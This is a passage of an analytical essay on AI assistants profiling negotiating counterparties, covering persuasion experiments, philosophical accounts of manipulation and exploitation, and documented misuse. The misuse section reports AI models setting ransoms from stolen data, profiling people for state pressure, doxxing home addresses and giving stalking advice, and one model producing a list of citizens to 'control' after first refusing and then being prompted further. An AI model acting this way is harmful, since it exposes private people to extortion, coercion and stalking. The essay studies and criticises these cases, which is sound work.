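Much of the concern about tailored influence assumes that tailoring works. The best-known evidence that it does is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people in the United States debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly assigned side against another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these facts to choose persuasive arguments. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

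The table shows how much each kind of opponent changed the odds that participants would agree more with the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal information.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal information | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

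Only GPT-4 with personal information did clearly better than a human. The 81% combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the information, though people often cite it as the effect of personalisation alone. Separating the two requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the information. The original paper reported that this difference was also statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *Author Correction* (September 2026) attributed that finding to a calculation error. The information raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a range from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the effect could be large or nonexistent. The comparison had only 150 people in each group.

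A much larger experiment found that personal information made little difference. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the model's position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

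Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalising a model's replies. The simplest was to give the model the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. They also trained models on conversations that included this information and nine other facts about the participant, such as age, education and party. Finally, they trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies using all of this information. Without personalisation, a conversation shifted people's opinions by 8.5 points. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, about a twentieth of that, and none of the three methods ever added more than one point.

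Telling a model to argue with plenty of facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. Models became less persuasive when told to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out and listen to the participant's views before arguing. The models that used the most facts also made more false claims. When one version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. A car buyer may therefore be at greater risk from an assistant that gives the seller impressive but false claims about the car than from one that knows the buyer's age and politics.

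The two experiments conflict less than their main results suggest. After the correction, the smaller experiment is compatible with personalisation having almost no effect. The larger one, which had enough participants to detect a very small effect, found one. The format may also matter, because GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debates and so had to choose its arguments carefully. In the longer conversations, a model could make many arguments and might find an effective one without knowing anything about the person. Salvi and colleagues suspect that personal information mainly changed which issues GPT-4 raised, since its writing style stayed the same, but neither experiment tested this explanation.

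Research from 2026 hasn't settled whether tailoring makes an assistant more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people to decide on a budget for a flood barrier in an invented city. Participants first read advice from experts who wanted money set aside for risks, then talked to an assistant, based on GPT-5.4, that argued against the experts. It used the same arguments with everyone, but for some people it explained them with examples from their work, studies or hobbies, and for some it added praise and emojis. The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either personal examples or friendliness made it less persuasive, and adding both made it about as persuasive as the plain version. The assistant told people when it was using their background, which may have put them off, so undisclosed tailoring might be more persuasive.

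Yazan and colleagues also describe how easily researchers can mistake the effect of a good argument for the effect of tailoring. In three experiments by Lin and colleagues, personalisation looked like the most effective of a chatbot's strategies. In a fourth, they added a group who received no personalised answers, and found no significant difference between that group and the one that did.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, each with about 650 Americans. Participants read six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some to a different kind of person, and the rest were generic. Matched posts increased donations in the second experiment, and mismatched posts reduced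 them in the first. An inaccurate profile can therefore be worse than none, as in the pricing example, though ten cents is a very small stake.

Tailoring may persuade better when the profile is psychological. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes experiments in which Matz and colleagues matched AI-written messages to people's psychological profiles in marketing, politics and health. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), these tailored messages were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring a message to someone's age or political party does little if she doesn't think of herself in those terms, and that tailoring to personality and moral values should work better. But assistants often get those traits wrong.

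A message that people find persuasive may not change what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot asked for charitable donations. Its emotional language and apparent personality affected how much people trusted it but did not consistently affect what they gave. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence to say whether models or humans are more persuasive overall, and lists personalisation among the factors researchers still need to test systematically.

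The two largest effects in dispute are both changes in opinion. People can change their minds about school uniforms in a survey without consequences, but a sales director who agrees to a lower price has to justify it to her company. This gives her more reason to resist, so tailored arguments might work even less well on her. However, a user can also profit from a profile without persuading anybody. If the employee knows when her quarter ends, he can wait until then to negotiate, and his arguments don't have to be any better. The experiments also gave the models facts such as age, hobbies and political views, and measured the average effect on ordinary people. None of them tested what happens when a model is told that somebody is grieving and asked to take advantage of it, so they provide little evidence about the cases that worry philosophers most.

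### When the assistant advises and a human speaks

The assistant in the supplier talks never contacts the sales director. It suggests that the employee act surprised at her figures, and he decides whether to do it. If he knows why the trick is supposed to work, he is responsible for using it, just as he would be if a colleague had suggested it. But we would also blame the colleague, and leaving somebody else to carry out the suggestion would not be much of a defence.

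The employee may not know why the trick works. Suppose the assistant has found the obituary of the sales director's husband and tells the employee only to raise the penalty clause late on Thursday. He does so in good faith, and the director gives way because she is exhausted. Rudinow described a man who wanted a bed in a psychiatric ward and fooled a police officer into thinking he was suicidal. The officer took him to the hospital, where the rules forced the psychiatrist to admit him, although she saw through the act. The man is to blame, not the officer he fooled. With an assistant, there may be no such person to blame, because the director's grief can be exploited without any human intending it.

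Philosophers have proposed several ways to deal with influence that nobody intended. One could say that manipulation never requires an intention, that it always does and software therefore can't manipulate, or that software manipulates only in a looser sense. On Klenk's account, software manipulates if it operates without regard to whether it gives people reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions blaming designers who didn't take enough care to prevent manipulative behaviour. This seems the most useful approach for an assistant, because it identifies people who could have acted differently. Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate by trying to get her way while being reckless about how she does it. A company would be similarly reckless if it trained an assistant to find whatever gets users the best deal and never checked what the assistant was finding. European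 law bans some manipulative AI systems, and AI companies have their own rules on targeted persuasion, but a company could meet both and still be reckless in Baron's sense.

A company can't count on users to filter out every manipulative suggestion, and the same suggestion may reach thousands of them. Users sometimes reject bad advice, as the players in Zhu and colleagues' bargaining games did. But in Yazan and colleagues' flood-barrier experiment, most of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version of it they got. Cheng and colleagues also found that assistants tend to tell users they are in the right, so a user who asks whether a tactic is fair may get too favorable an answer.

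The assistant could leave more of the decision to the user by explaining its advice. If it told the employee that it had suggested late Thursday because the sales director was recently widowed and would be tired, many employees would refuse, and those who went ahead would be fully responsible. But the explanation would also reveal a sensitive fact about her. If the assistant has good reason not to mention her bereavement, it should not base a tactic on it either.

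### Adapting to the other person

An experienced negotiator could object that adapting to the other person is most of her job. She discusses numbers with one supplier and football with another, notices when someone is getting tired, and saves her best argument for the person who will appreciate it. Nobody calls this manipulation. If she can do this by instinct, it is hard to see why a less skilled person shouldn't do it with an assistant's help.

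Some philosophers would support the negotiator. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because people constantly use small non-rational influences to get along, such as calming somebody's insecurities to make a conversation easier. Sarah Buss points out that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that cultivating romantic love often involves manipulation and may require it. The negotiator could add that she cannot avoid influencing people, since every offer has some length and arrives at some time of day.

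The last point is weaker than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument with the case of Jones, who is riding a crowded underground train to a job interview. He can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Likewise, the employee has to hold the meeting at some hour, but that doesn't entitle him to pick the hour when a widow is least able to think.

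Most of what a good negotiator does is also fair by at least two of the three accounts. Choosing the argument that matters most to a supplier gives him a better reason to agree, and chatting about football exploits no weakness, though Klenk's account may be broad enough to count it as manipulation. The objection therefore shows that adapting to people is often harmless, but it doesn't support tactics that exploit self-doubt or grief. The same distinction applies in Cohen's own example, where calming the sales director's insecurities would help her negotiate and feeding them would make her worse at it.

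A profile also differs from what a negotiator notices in a meeting because it can include facts the other person doesn't know the negotiator has. The sales director knows what she says and how she looks there, so she can hide her tiredness or ask for a break. But if she doesn't know the employee has read an obituary, she can't guard against its use.

Bluffing about price is harder to judge. People accept trickery in games because the players expect it, and professional negotiators know that the other side may claim it can't go any lower. If that is part of the game, a bluff may not be wrong, even though it is meant to create a false belief. But a negotiator who expects bluffs about price hasn't thereby agreed to let the other side exploit their grief. And a private buyer looking at a car may not think he is playing a game.

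Alan Strudler says a tactic is manipulative if it works only because the other person doesn't know how it works. This suggests that the employee can check a tactic by asking whether it would still work if he told the sales director why he chose it. He could say, "I kept this short because I heard you prefer that", or "I can sign before your quarter ends if you can lower the price", and both tactics would work as well as before. If he said, "I questioned your figures because I heard you doubt yourself", the tactic would fail. The check misses nagging, which works even when everyone can see it, and it would rule out the ordinary bluffs about price that professionals expect from each other.

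## How the relationship between the parties changes what is fair

Professional negotiators expect each other to bluff about price, and most also expect the other side to have done some research. One can therefore defend profiling as part of negotiating, just as studying an opponent is plainly part of some games. But the reasons players accept being studied may not apply to a car buyer or a manager.

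### Where people accept being studied

Before a tournament, a chess player can look up her opponent's past games in a database, find an opening he handles badly, and play it. Nobody thinks she has wronged him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) uses a similar example to show that taking advantage of a weakness isn't always wrong. Her opponent knew that others would study his games, he can study hers, and she looks only at his chess. If she found out that his daughter was in hospital and mentioned it as they sat down to play, the fact that he had entered a tournament wouldn't excuse her.

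Competitors who expect rivals to study them may still object to their methods. *Overwhelming evidence shows impermissible scouting scheme in Michigan football program* (2025) describes a ruling by the NCAA, which governs most American college sport. Over three seasons, Michigan staff member Connor Stalions bought tickets to future opponents' games and sent people to film the staff who signalled plays from the sidelines. ClickOnDetroit's *86 takeaways from 74-page NCAA report on Michigan football sign-stealing investigation, punishment* (2025) reports 56 instances, covering 13 opponents and 52 games. Anyone with a ticket could see the signals, and teams routinely study recordings of each other's games, but the colleges compete under a rule against scouting future opponents in person. Those that followed the rule gave up an opportunity that Michigan took.

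American trial lawyers also study jurors, who haven't entered a contest. The American Bar Association's *Lawyer Reviewing Jurors’ Internet Presence* (Formal Opinion 466, 2014) lets a lawyer read whatever a juror has posted publicly, before and during the trial, unless a law or court order forbids it. The lawyer may not contact the juror, ask for access to private posts, or get somebody else to do either. The association says that reading public pages is like driving down the juror's street, while asking to see private posts is like stopping the car and asking to look inside the house.

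The main reason for letting lawyers look up jurors is the public interest in finding biased ones. Lawyers should not use this research to embarrass or burden a juror, and if they discover that one has committed a crime or fraud connected with the case, they have to act, if necessary by telling the court. The association also suggests that judges warn jurors that lawyers may look them up. Jurors can't easily get out of serving, so a warning doesn't amount to consent, but it lets them check what they have made public.

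Judges can set stricter limits. Bloomberg Law's *Jury Selection 2.0* describes a 2016 copyright trial in which Oracle and Google agreed not to research jurors' social media after the judge advised against it. The judge was concerned about jurors' privacy, and also that jurors might investigate the lawyers and the case in return, and that lawyers would make "improper personal appeals" to individual jurors. Opinion 466 deals with how lawyers obtain information and gives little guidance on such appeals. A lawyer who learned that a juror coached children's football could talk about teamwork throughout his closing speech without contacting her. The comparison with driving down a street also fits a lawyer reading a juror's page better than it fits an assistant inferring her religion from ten years of posts.

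In all of these settings, people can know that others may study them, both sides work under the same rules, and the research is limited to a subject such as chess openings or a juror's bias. The supplier talks are fairly similar. The sales director expects the purchasing employee to look into her past deals and her authority to sign, and she can find out the same about him. But no rules set the boundary between her professional record and her private life. In the car sale, the buyer may not expect a private seller to research him, and he probably hasn't researched her.

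### Carr's poker analogy

Albert Carr's 1968 *Harvard Business Review* article "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?" is the best-known argument that business has its own rules. A teaching outline, *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, breaks the argument into steps, and the table pairs each step with an objection.

| Carr's claim | Objection |
|---|---|
| Normal business practice breaks everyday moral rules, such as telling the whole truth | Everyday morality may not require people to reveal everything, such as their lowest price |
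| Most businesspeople accept these practices | People can accept something that is wrong |
| Businesses need them to survive and succeed | Surviving and succeeding are different, and needing a practice doesn't make it right |
| Businesspeople who follow everyday morality do so out of self-interest | Their motives don't show how they ought to act |
| Business, like poker, has its own ethics, so everyday rules don't apply | People's livelihoods depend on business, and not everyone has agreed to play |
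| Obeying the law is enough | Some legal practices are unfair |

The argument relies mostly on a comparison with poker. In *The Poker Analogy (Carr)*, Lee reduces it to three lines: bluffing is permissible in poker, running a business is like playing poker, and so bluffing is permissible in business. He would test it by asking what, if anything, makes ordinary morality inapplicable to poker, and whether business shares that feature.

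One plausible answer is that poker players have chosen to play. Sinnicks (2021), in *On the Analogy Between Business and Sport*, points out that someone who steps into a boxing ring becomes "fair game" in a way that a person walking down the street does not. People can choose individual deals, but not whether to take part in the market, because they have to earn a living. *Of Dice and Men* objects instead that Carr treats all games as if they were poker. Only some games allow bluffing, so even if business is a game, it may not be one of them.

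Expecting a tactic also doesn't mean agreeing to it. Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), quotes an example from the philosopher Arthur Applbaum. Someone buying a used car may fully expect the dealer to lie about its defects, but that doesn't give the dealer a right to lie. Likewise, assuming that everybody looks everybody up doesn't mean a buyer has agreed to let the seller do it.

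Even if Carr is right about bluffing, his poker analogy doesn't justify building a profile of someone else's life, because it only covers what players may hide or pretend about their own position. A poker player may mislead the others about her own cards, watch their faces and remember how they bet, but that doesn't mean she may find out which of them is behind on his mortgage and can't afford to call her bet. Carr's claim that obeying the law is enough would permit profiling, but it would also permit any lawful way of exploiting the sales director's bereavement, and the poker analogy doesn't support that.

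Heath has a better argument for special rules, because it doesn't depend on consent. He thinks the benefits to outsiders justify competition. Athletes might all prefer to train less, but spectators gain when athletes train hard. When sellers undercut each other, buyers gain, and everyone can see from prices how scarce things are. A firm may therefore bargain hard, but it may not use even legal tactics that defeat the purpose of competing, such as labelling a food "now fat free" when it never contained any fat.

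He is particularly critical of firms that exploit knowledge others lack. In 1994, Hungarian paprika makers were improving the colour of their product with ground-up old paint, much of it containing lead, which put pressure on other makers to do the same. But a seller's knowledge of her buyer can make a market more efficient. In the earlier pricing example, perfect knowledge let the seller make every worthwhile sale but left the buyer with no gain, so we can't tell from efficiency alone whether she treated the buyer fairly.

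### Profiting from someone's need

Suppose cars like the seller's sell for about $4,500 and she would accept $4,000. The buyer's van has broken down, and he would lose so much work without transport on Monday that he would pay up to $5,500 today. She learns this from an assistant and holds out for $5,300. He is still $200 better off than without a car, and she gets $1,300 more than her minimum, but many people would say she exploited him, meaning she took unfair advantage of his situation.

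The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests the idea that a price is unfair if one party takes most of the gain. In its example, a man charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the gain. If unequal gains made a deal exploitative, the hiker would be exploiting the seller.

Alan Wertheimer proposed a different standard in 1996. A fair price is what something would sell for in a competitive market where both sides had the same information and neither was under undue pressure. By that standard, the car's fair price is about $4,500, perhaps with a little extra for same-day handover, and the rest of the $5,300 comes from the buyer's emergency.

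John Locke reached a similar view in 1661. He thought a merchant could charge more for corn in a town close to famine, since that was the market price there, but could not charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for a £100 anchor. If a transport strike had pushed up the price of every used car in town to $5,300, Locke would let the seller charge that price. She can learn the market price from adverts, so a profile helps her mainly by showing whether this particular buyer is in trouble.

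Wertheimer's standard may be too strict. Universities charge students for knowledge they lack, and somebody who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich, but neither seems unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the severity and source of the pressure matter. Paying more because you forgot your lunch is different from paying more because somebody stole it, or because you are starving. A breakdown that threatens a man's wages is more serious than a missed lunch but much less serious than being lost in a desert, so a modest premium might be fair where $800 is not.

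Another objection is the nonworseness claim. The seller had no duty to sell the man her car, and he couldn't have complained if she had kept it, so it seems odd that he can complain about a sale that leaves him better off. Most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt this claim, and it is weak here anyway because she was always going to sell. Without the profile, she would probably have charged him about $4,500, so the profile cost him about $800. The claim is stronger if the profile makes a sale possible, for instance by showing that a poorer buyer could pay only $4,100, so that she lowers her price.

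Preventing exploitation can make things worse for the exploited. Closing a sweatshop, for example, can leave its workers without jobs. An assistant that declines to look for the buyer's troubles does not create this risk, because the seller still wants to sell.

A profile also affects how much we can blame the seller. Benjamin Ferguson argues that an unfair gain is exploitation only if the person who gains believes, or ought to have believed, that it wrongs the other. A seller who asked $5,300 without knowing about the van might just have been lucky. Once an assistant has told her about it, she can't use that excuse. If the assistant tells her only to hold firm at $5,300, she may not know why the buyer is likely to accept, but she could have asked.

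### Colleagues and continuing relationships

Heath limits his special rules to markets. Inside a firm, he argues, people depend on trust and on returning favours, and managers often have great power over their staff, so everyone has to show more restraint. He compares colleagues to teammates, who owe each other more than they owe their rivals. Baily (2024), in *Reconciling Traditional Morality and the Morality of Competition*, argues that competing can fit ordinary morality and that markets don't need a separate one. Both would apply ordinary morality to colleagues, so their dispute matters little for the pay talk.

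The golden rule is a better guide in the pay talk than in competition between businesses. As Heath observes, we don't want the owner of a petrol station to ask how he would like it if the station across the street cut its prices. But the employee can usefully ask how she would like it if her manager asked an assistant about her debts and her husband's redundancy, learned that she couldn't afford to leave, and offered her no raise. She would think this a betrayal, and the manager's power over her would make it worse. He has less to fear from her, but she would break the same trust if she used his medical treatment to time her request.

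Colleagues compete for things like bonuses and promotions, and a request for a rise is partly a negotiation. The employee can find out when the budget closes and prepare evidence of her work. But her manager hasn't agreed to have his health used against him, and they will have to work together afterwards. Prying could also be against her own interests. If it would gain her £600 and there is a one in ten chance that he finds out, it is worthwhile only if losing his trust would cost her less than £6,000. His reviews and references could easily cost her more than that over a few years.

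How people react to learning that someone has looked them up is partly guesswork. The predictions below come from experienced lawyers and aren't backed by measurements. Some social networks tell members who has viewed their pages, so a juror may learn that a lawyer has looked her up. The American Bar Association compares this to a neighbour recognising the lawyer's car in the street, and suggests that a judge's warning would stop jurors from thinking the lawyer had acted improperly. The New York County Lawyers' Association was stricter because it thought that finding out "might tend to influence the juror's conduct". In the ABA Journal's *Lawyers may look at what jurors post online*, Ignatius Grande, co-chair of a New York State Bar Association committee on social media, agrees that a notification can affect a juror.

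The petition against Samaritans Radar shows that some people object strongly even to monitoring meant to help. A manager who learned that his employee had asked an assistant to profile him would probably take it more personally. He might also ask an assistant about her, just as the judge in the Oracle case feared that jurors would look up the lawyers.

The supplier talks can move towards this kind of relationship. Heath accepts that long-term contracts bring cooperation into the market. If the purchasing employee expects to deal with the sales director for five years, he has more reason to treat her as he would a colleague than if he were placing a single order.

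### Landlord and tenant

When one side has much more power, the same search can benefit the two sides very unequally. Suppose a flat's market rent is £1,000 a month and the tenant is renewing her lease for a year. Moving would cost her £1,800, so she would pay up to £1,150 a month to stay. If she left, the landlord would lose a month's rent finding a new tenant, so he would accept as little as about £917 a month to keep her. If he knew her limit, he could therefore charge up to £150 a month above the market rent, whereas she could save at most about £83 a month by knowing his.

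The numbers don't include what a move would mean to her. If the landlord asks for too much, he may have an empty flat for a month, but she may have to take her children out of their school. She also can't avoid negotiating, because she has to live somewhere. Sinnicks cites David Hume's example of a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Hume thought it absurd to say that the man consents to the captain's authority by staying on board. It would be just as strange to say that by renting a home, a tenant agrees to let landlords study her life.

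The weaker party can also act unfairly. If the landlord were about to lose the flat to his bank and a tenant used this to get a rent far below the market, she would be exploiting him on Wertheimer's account. As Kuyumcuoğlu explains in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, that account considers only the transaction, not which party is better off overall. Ruth Sample criticises it as conservative. Robert Goodin gives more weight to power, since he thinks exploitation breaks a duty to protect the vulnerable, whatever made them so. But his view can also favour a landlord, since an elderly widow who lets out one flat to a corporate lawyer could easily be the more vulnerable of the two.

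Fairness also depends on what each side wants from the other. If the tenant looks up tribunal rulings to recover a deposit the landlord owes her, she is asking only for what is already hers. The landlord can fairly check whether she has paid her rent, because he relies on her to pay it in future. Neither needs the other's medical history for these purposes. Separate laws restrict how landlords screen applicants, but those laws alone don't determine whether a negotiation with a sitting tenant is fair.

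### Who gains from cheap research

The best argument for letting assistants profile people is that the rich can already pay for it. A large landlord or a company can hire investigators, and a wealthy party to a lawsuit can hire consultants to study the jury. Chen and colleagues' agent did comparable work for under three dollars. If assistants refused to do it, ordinary people would lose help that the wealthy would still have.

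This argument is strong for facts about what the other side has done. The American Bar Association quotes Oregon's bar as saying that reading an opponent's public website is no different from reading a magazine. A tenant without a lawyer could use an assistant to find the rulings against her landlord that a lawyer would have found.

But when research becomes easy, people may come to expect it. In 2010, Missouri's supreme court held that lawyers must make reasonable efforts to look up potential jurors' past lawsuits in the state's online records. A company might similarly start to expect its purchasing staff to profile every supplier's negotiator, including staff who would rather not. Heath describes how athletes who all train harder can finish in the same order as before. Negotiators who profile each other may likewise gain no advantage. Harder training at least gives spectators a better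 race, but it is hard to see who outside the negotiation benefits from the profiles.

Easier research may also help the stronger side more. A landlord with 50 flats who could add £150 a month to every rent would make an extra £90,000 a year, while a tenant has only her own lease to negotiate. He also has records of how previous tenants responded to rent increases, and he loses less if a negotiation fails. These advantages matter most when he knows what each tenant fears or needs. They matter less when the research is about court rulings or who owns a building, because he probably knows those facts already and the tenant doesn't.

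An assistant could help both sides check each other's records but refuse to look into anyone's private troubles. The tenant would still get most of the information that is useful to her. A rich landlord could still hire an investigator, but he probably wouldn't pay one to study every tenant over £150 a month, whereas he might study them all if an assistant could do it for three dollars each.

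## Documented misuse of AI-made profiles

Fraudsters and government agents have used AI assistants to work out what particular people want, fear or can afford. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which investigate accounts on their own services and publish selected cases. Both companies prohibit such uses, and in most of the cases they banned the accounts.

### Extortion and fraud

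Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless they paid. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to set each victim's ransom, and wrote ransom notes that quoted the victim's exact finances and made threats based on its industry's regulations. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. There were also plans to blackmail individuals whose details were in the files. Anthropic banned the criminal's accounts and began building a detector for this kind of attack after the data had been stolen.

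When Claude set the ransom, it was estimating each victim's reservation price, the most that victim would pay. The seller in the car sale would like the same estimate for her buyer. The extortion is a crime because of the theft and the threat, but an assistant given only the request for an estimate might not detect either.

Romance scammers make similar estimates. In one case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a gang probably based in Cambodia advertised a dating service to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a receptionist passed them on to staff, who invented reasons for larger and larger payments. The gang calculated a "kill" value for each man, the amount it hoped to take from him at the end, and had ChatGPT include these values in daily reports. ChatGPT's part in the profiling was therefore largely clerical. OpenAI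 thinks the scam defrauded hundreds of people a month, but its evidence is mostly the scammers' own messages.

Other criminals leave more of the profiling to the model. Anthropic found that a user of a Russian-speaking hacking forum had used Claude to analyse data that malware had stolen from people's computers. Claude sorted the websites each person visited, ranked their interests and built a profile of their behaviour, which could help a thief decide whom to target next.

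Two documented cases of AI-assisted fraud depended mainly on false identities, so they are better evidence about impersonation than about profiling victims. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks in April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 users, who had to pay to keep chatting. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that OpenAI investigated after a tip from WhatsApp. Its members posed as lovers, investment experts and police officers, and may have contacted hundreds of people.

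### Governments looking for leverage

An operation that Anthropic links to the Chinese government used Claude to look for people in Syria who could inform on Uyghur units in the country's new army. Claude turned messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups into profiles and picked out people with money trouble, separated families or fading political beliefs. The operator particularly noted those with relatives still in Xinjiang, because Chinese security services could pressure the relatives. Claude also drafted approaches in Syrian Arabic, which the operator didn't speak, and translated the replies. It refused several requests, including some about covert interrogation, but helped with much of the rest before Anthropic banned the accounts.

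A second Chinese operation compiled dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese church leaders, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong. Some were private citizens. The template covered each person's scandals and "grab handles", meaning weaknesses that officials could exploit. The negotiation consultant at NegoAI also has his AI agents list the other side's points of leverage, so his profiles and these dossiers could have similar headings, although the consequences for the people profiled are very different.

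Claude at first refused when a user in China asked for a weekly report on suppressing unrest. After further prompting, it produced guidance naming ten private citizens for the authorities to "control", for instance by stopping them from filing petitions.

Hostile groups also profile people without necessarily using AI. *Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) lists eight campaigns that drew on social media. North Korean groups posed as recruiters to reach software developers and defence staff. Others posed as journalists or researchers to win the trust of academics and politicians, and two criminal groups phoned company help desks to get into accounts. The activist collective Anonymous published the identities of about 1,000 members of extremist groups.

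The attackers worked out who held which job in five of the eight campaigns, and analysed how people behaved in only two. Facts about somebody's role are usually the fairest for a negotiator to use, but a fake recruiter also needs them to make a job offer believable. An assistant that used only professional facts would therefore protect the sales director's private life but do little to protect her from this kind of fraud.

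Casoria and Romano also built their own profiling system and tested it on volunteers' public data. It scored 97.3% on a measure that combines how many of the available facts a system finds with how many of its answers are right, and its inferences scored 4.73 out of 5. The system also predicted how each volunteer would rank several personalised approaches significantly better than chance. This shows that a profile can be used to predict which approach a person will prefer, but not whether they would fall for it, because the researchers didn't attack anyone.

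### Home addresses and stalking

In December 2025, reporters at the technology site Futurism asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for the addresses of 33 people who weren't public figures. Harrison Dupré reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that Grok gave a correct current home address for ten, an old address for seven and a correct work address for four. It often added phone numbers and relatives' names and addresses that the reporters hadn't requested. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude refused similar requests. xAI did not reply to the reporters.

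In about a dozen cases, Grok returned details of other people, often with similar names. Those people could also be harmed. If the seller in the car sale went to confront a buyer whose payment had bounced, she could end up at a stranger's door.

The reporters were testing Grok and meant no harm to the people they looked up. The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) still classes the disclosures as an actual harm, because it counts the breach of privacy itself. Grok had also answered strangers in public. Wilkins's *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address* describes how it seems to have posted the well-known sports media founder's address on X after he shared a photo of his vandalised lawn. Harrison Dupré's *Elon Musk’s Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking* describes a later test in which Grok gave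 reporters advice on stalking.

A 2026 criminal case had an actual victim, but the AI's role in it is less clear. In March, a 25-year-old Florida man began telling ChatGPT about a girlfriend who had just left him. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today, says he described her interests and the places she often went, then threatened to kill her. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Police learned that he had also been harassing her by phone, text and social media, and arrested him in May. He later admitted the charges, as Colton (2026) reports in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*, and the court put him on probation.

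The police received the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, so the case doesn't show that the AI built a profile or helped him. He had been with the woman for six months and already knew where she went, so a rule against looking people up wouldn't have protected her. OpenAI's review of his conversations did lead to his arrest.

### Personalised phishing

Phishing means sending a deceptive message to get someone to click a link, hand over a password or send money. *Spear phishing* tailors the message to one person. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether AI could carry out spear phishing entirely by itself. Their tool gathered information about each target, wrote a "vulnerability profile" and used it to compose an e-mail. They divided 101 participants into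 four groups and counted how many clicked the link.

| Who wrote the e-mail | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary phishing e-mail | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

The AI did as well as the experts, but each group had only about 25 people if the four groups were equal in size. In a group that small, the true rate behind a result of 54% could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 73%. It's also unclear how much of the gain came from the profile, because the arbitrary e-mails, which didn't use one, may have been less convincing in other ways. To find out, the researchers would have needed a group that received equally well-written e-mails with no personal details.

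Later studies have not settled this. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated 35 e-mails that a language model had written using public social media data. The more personalised an e-mail seemed, the less suspicious they found it (correlation −0.49). But people can misjudge how they would respond to a real message, and the e-mails that seemed most personal may also have been the best written. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) measured real behaviour by sending AI-written phishing e-mails to 108 older volunteers. Some clicked, which confirms that such e-mails can work but doesn't show what personal details add.

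Personal details may well help more in phishing than they did in the political conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied, where they barely changed anyone's opinion. A fraudster needs only one careless click, and mentioning the target's current project makes a false sender look real. The seller in the car sale isn't pretending to be someone else, so these click rates aren't evidence that a profile would get her a better price.

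### Why incident counts don't give a rate

A long list of cases doesn't show what share of profiles people misuse. Calculating that share would require knowing how many people ask assistants about a named person and how many of them mean harm. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". A company can only count the misuse it recognises on its own service, and people rarely find out that someone has profiled them. The true number of cases could therefore be far higher than the published number and still be a tiny share of all requests.

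OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The estimate relies on OpenAI's internal signals, which would miss scams the company failed to detect. It also leaves out everyone who asks about a counterparty for an ordinary reason. The Futurism test measured how often Grok answered a request for an address, so it can't show how many of Grok's users make such requests, or why.

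### Telling a fraudster from a negotiator

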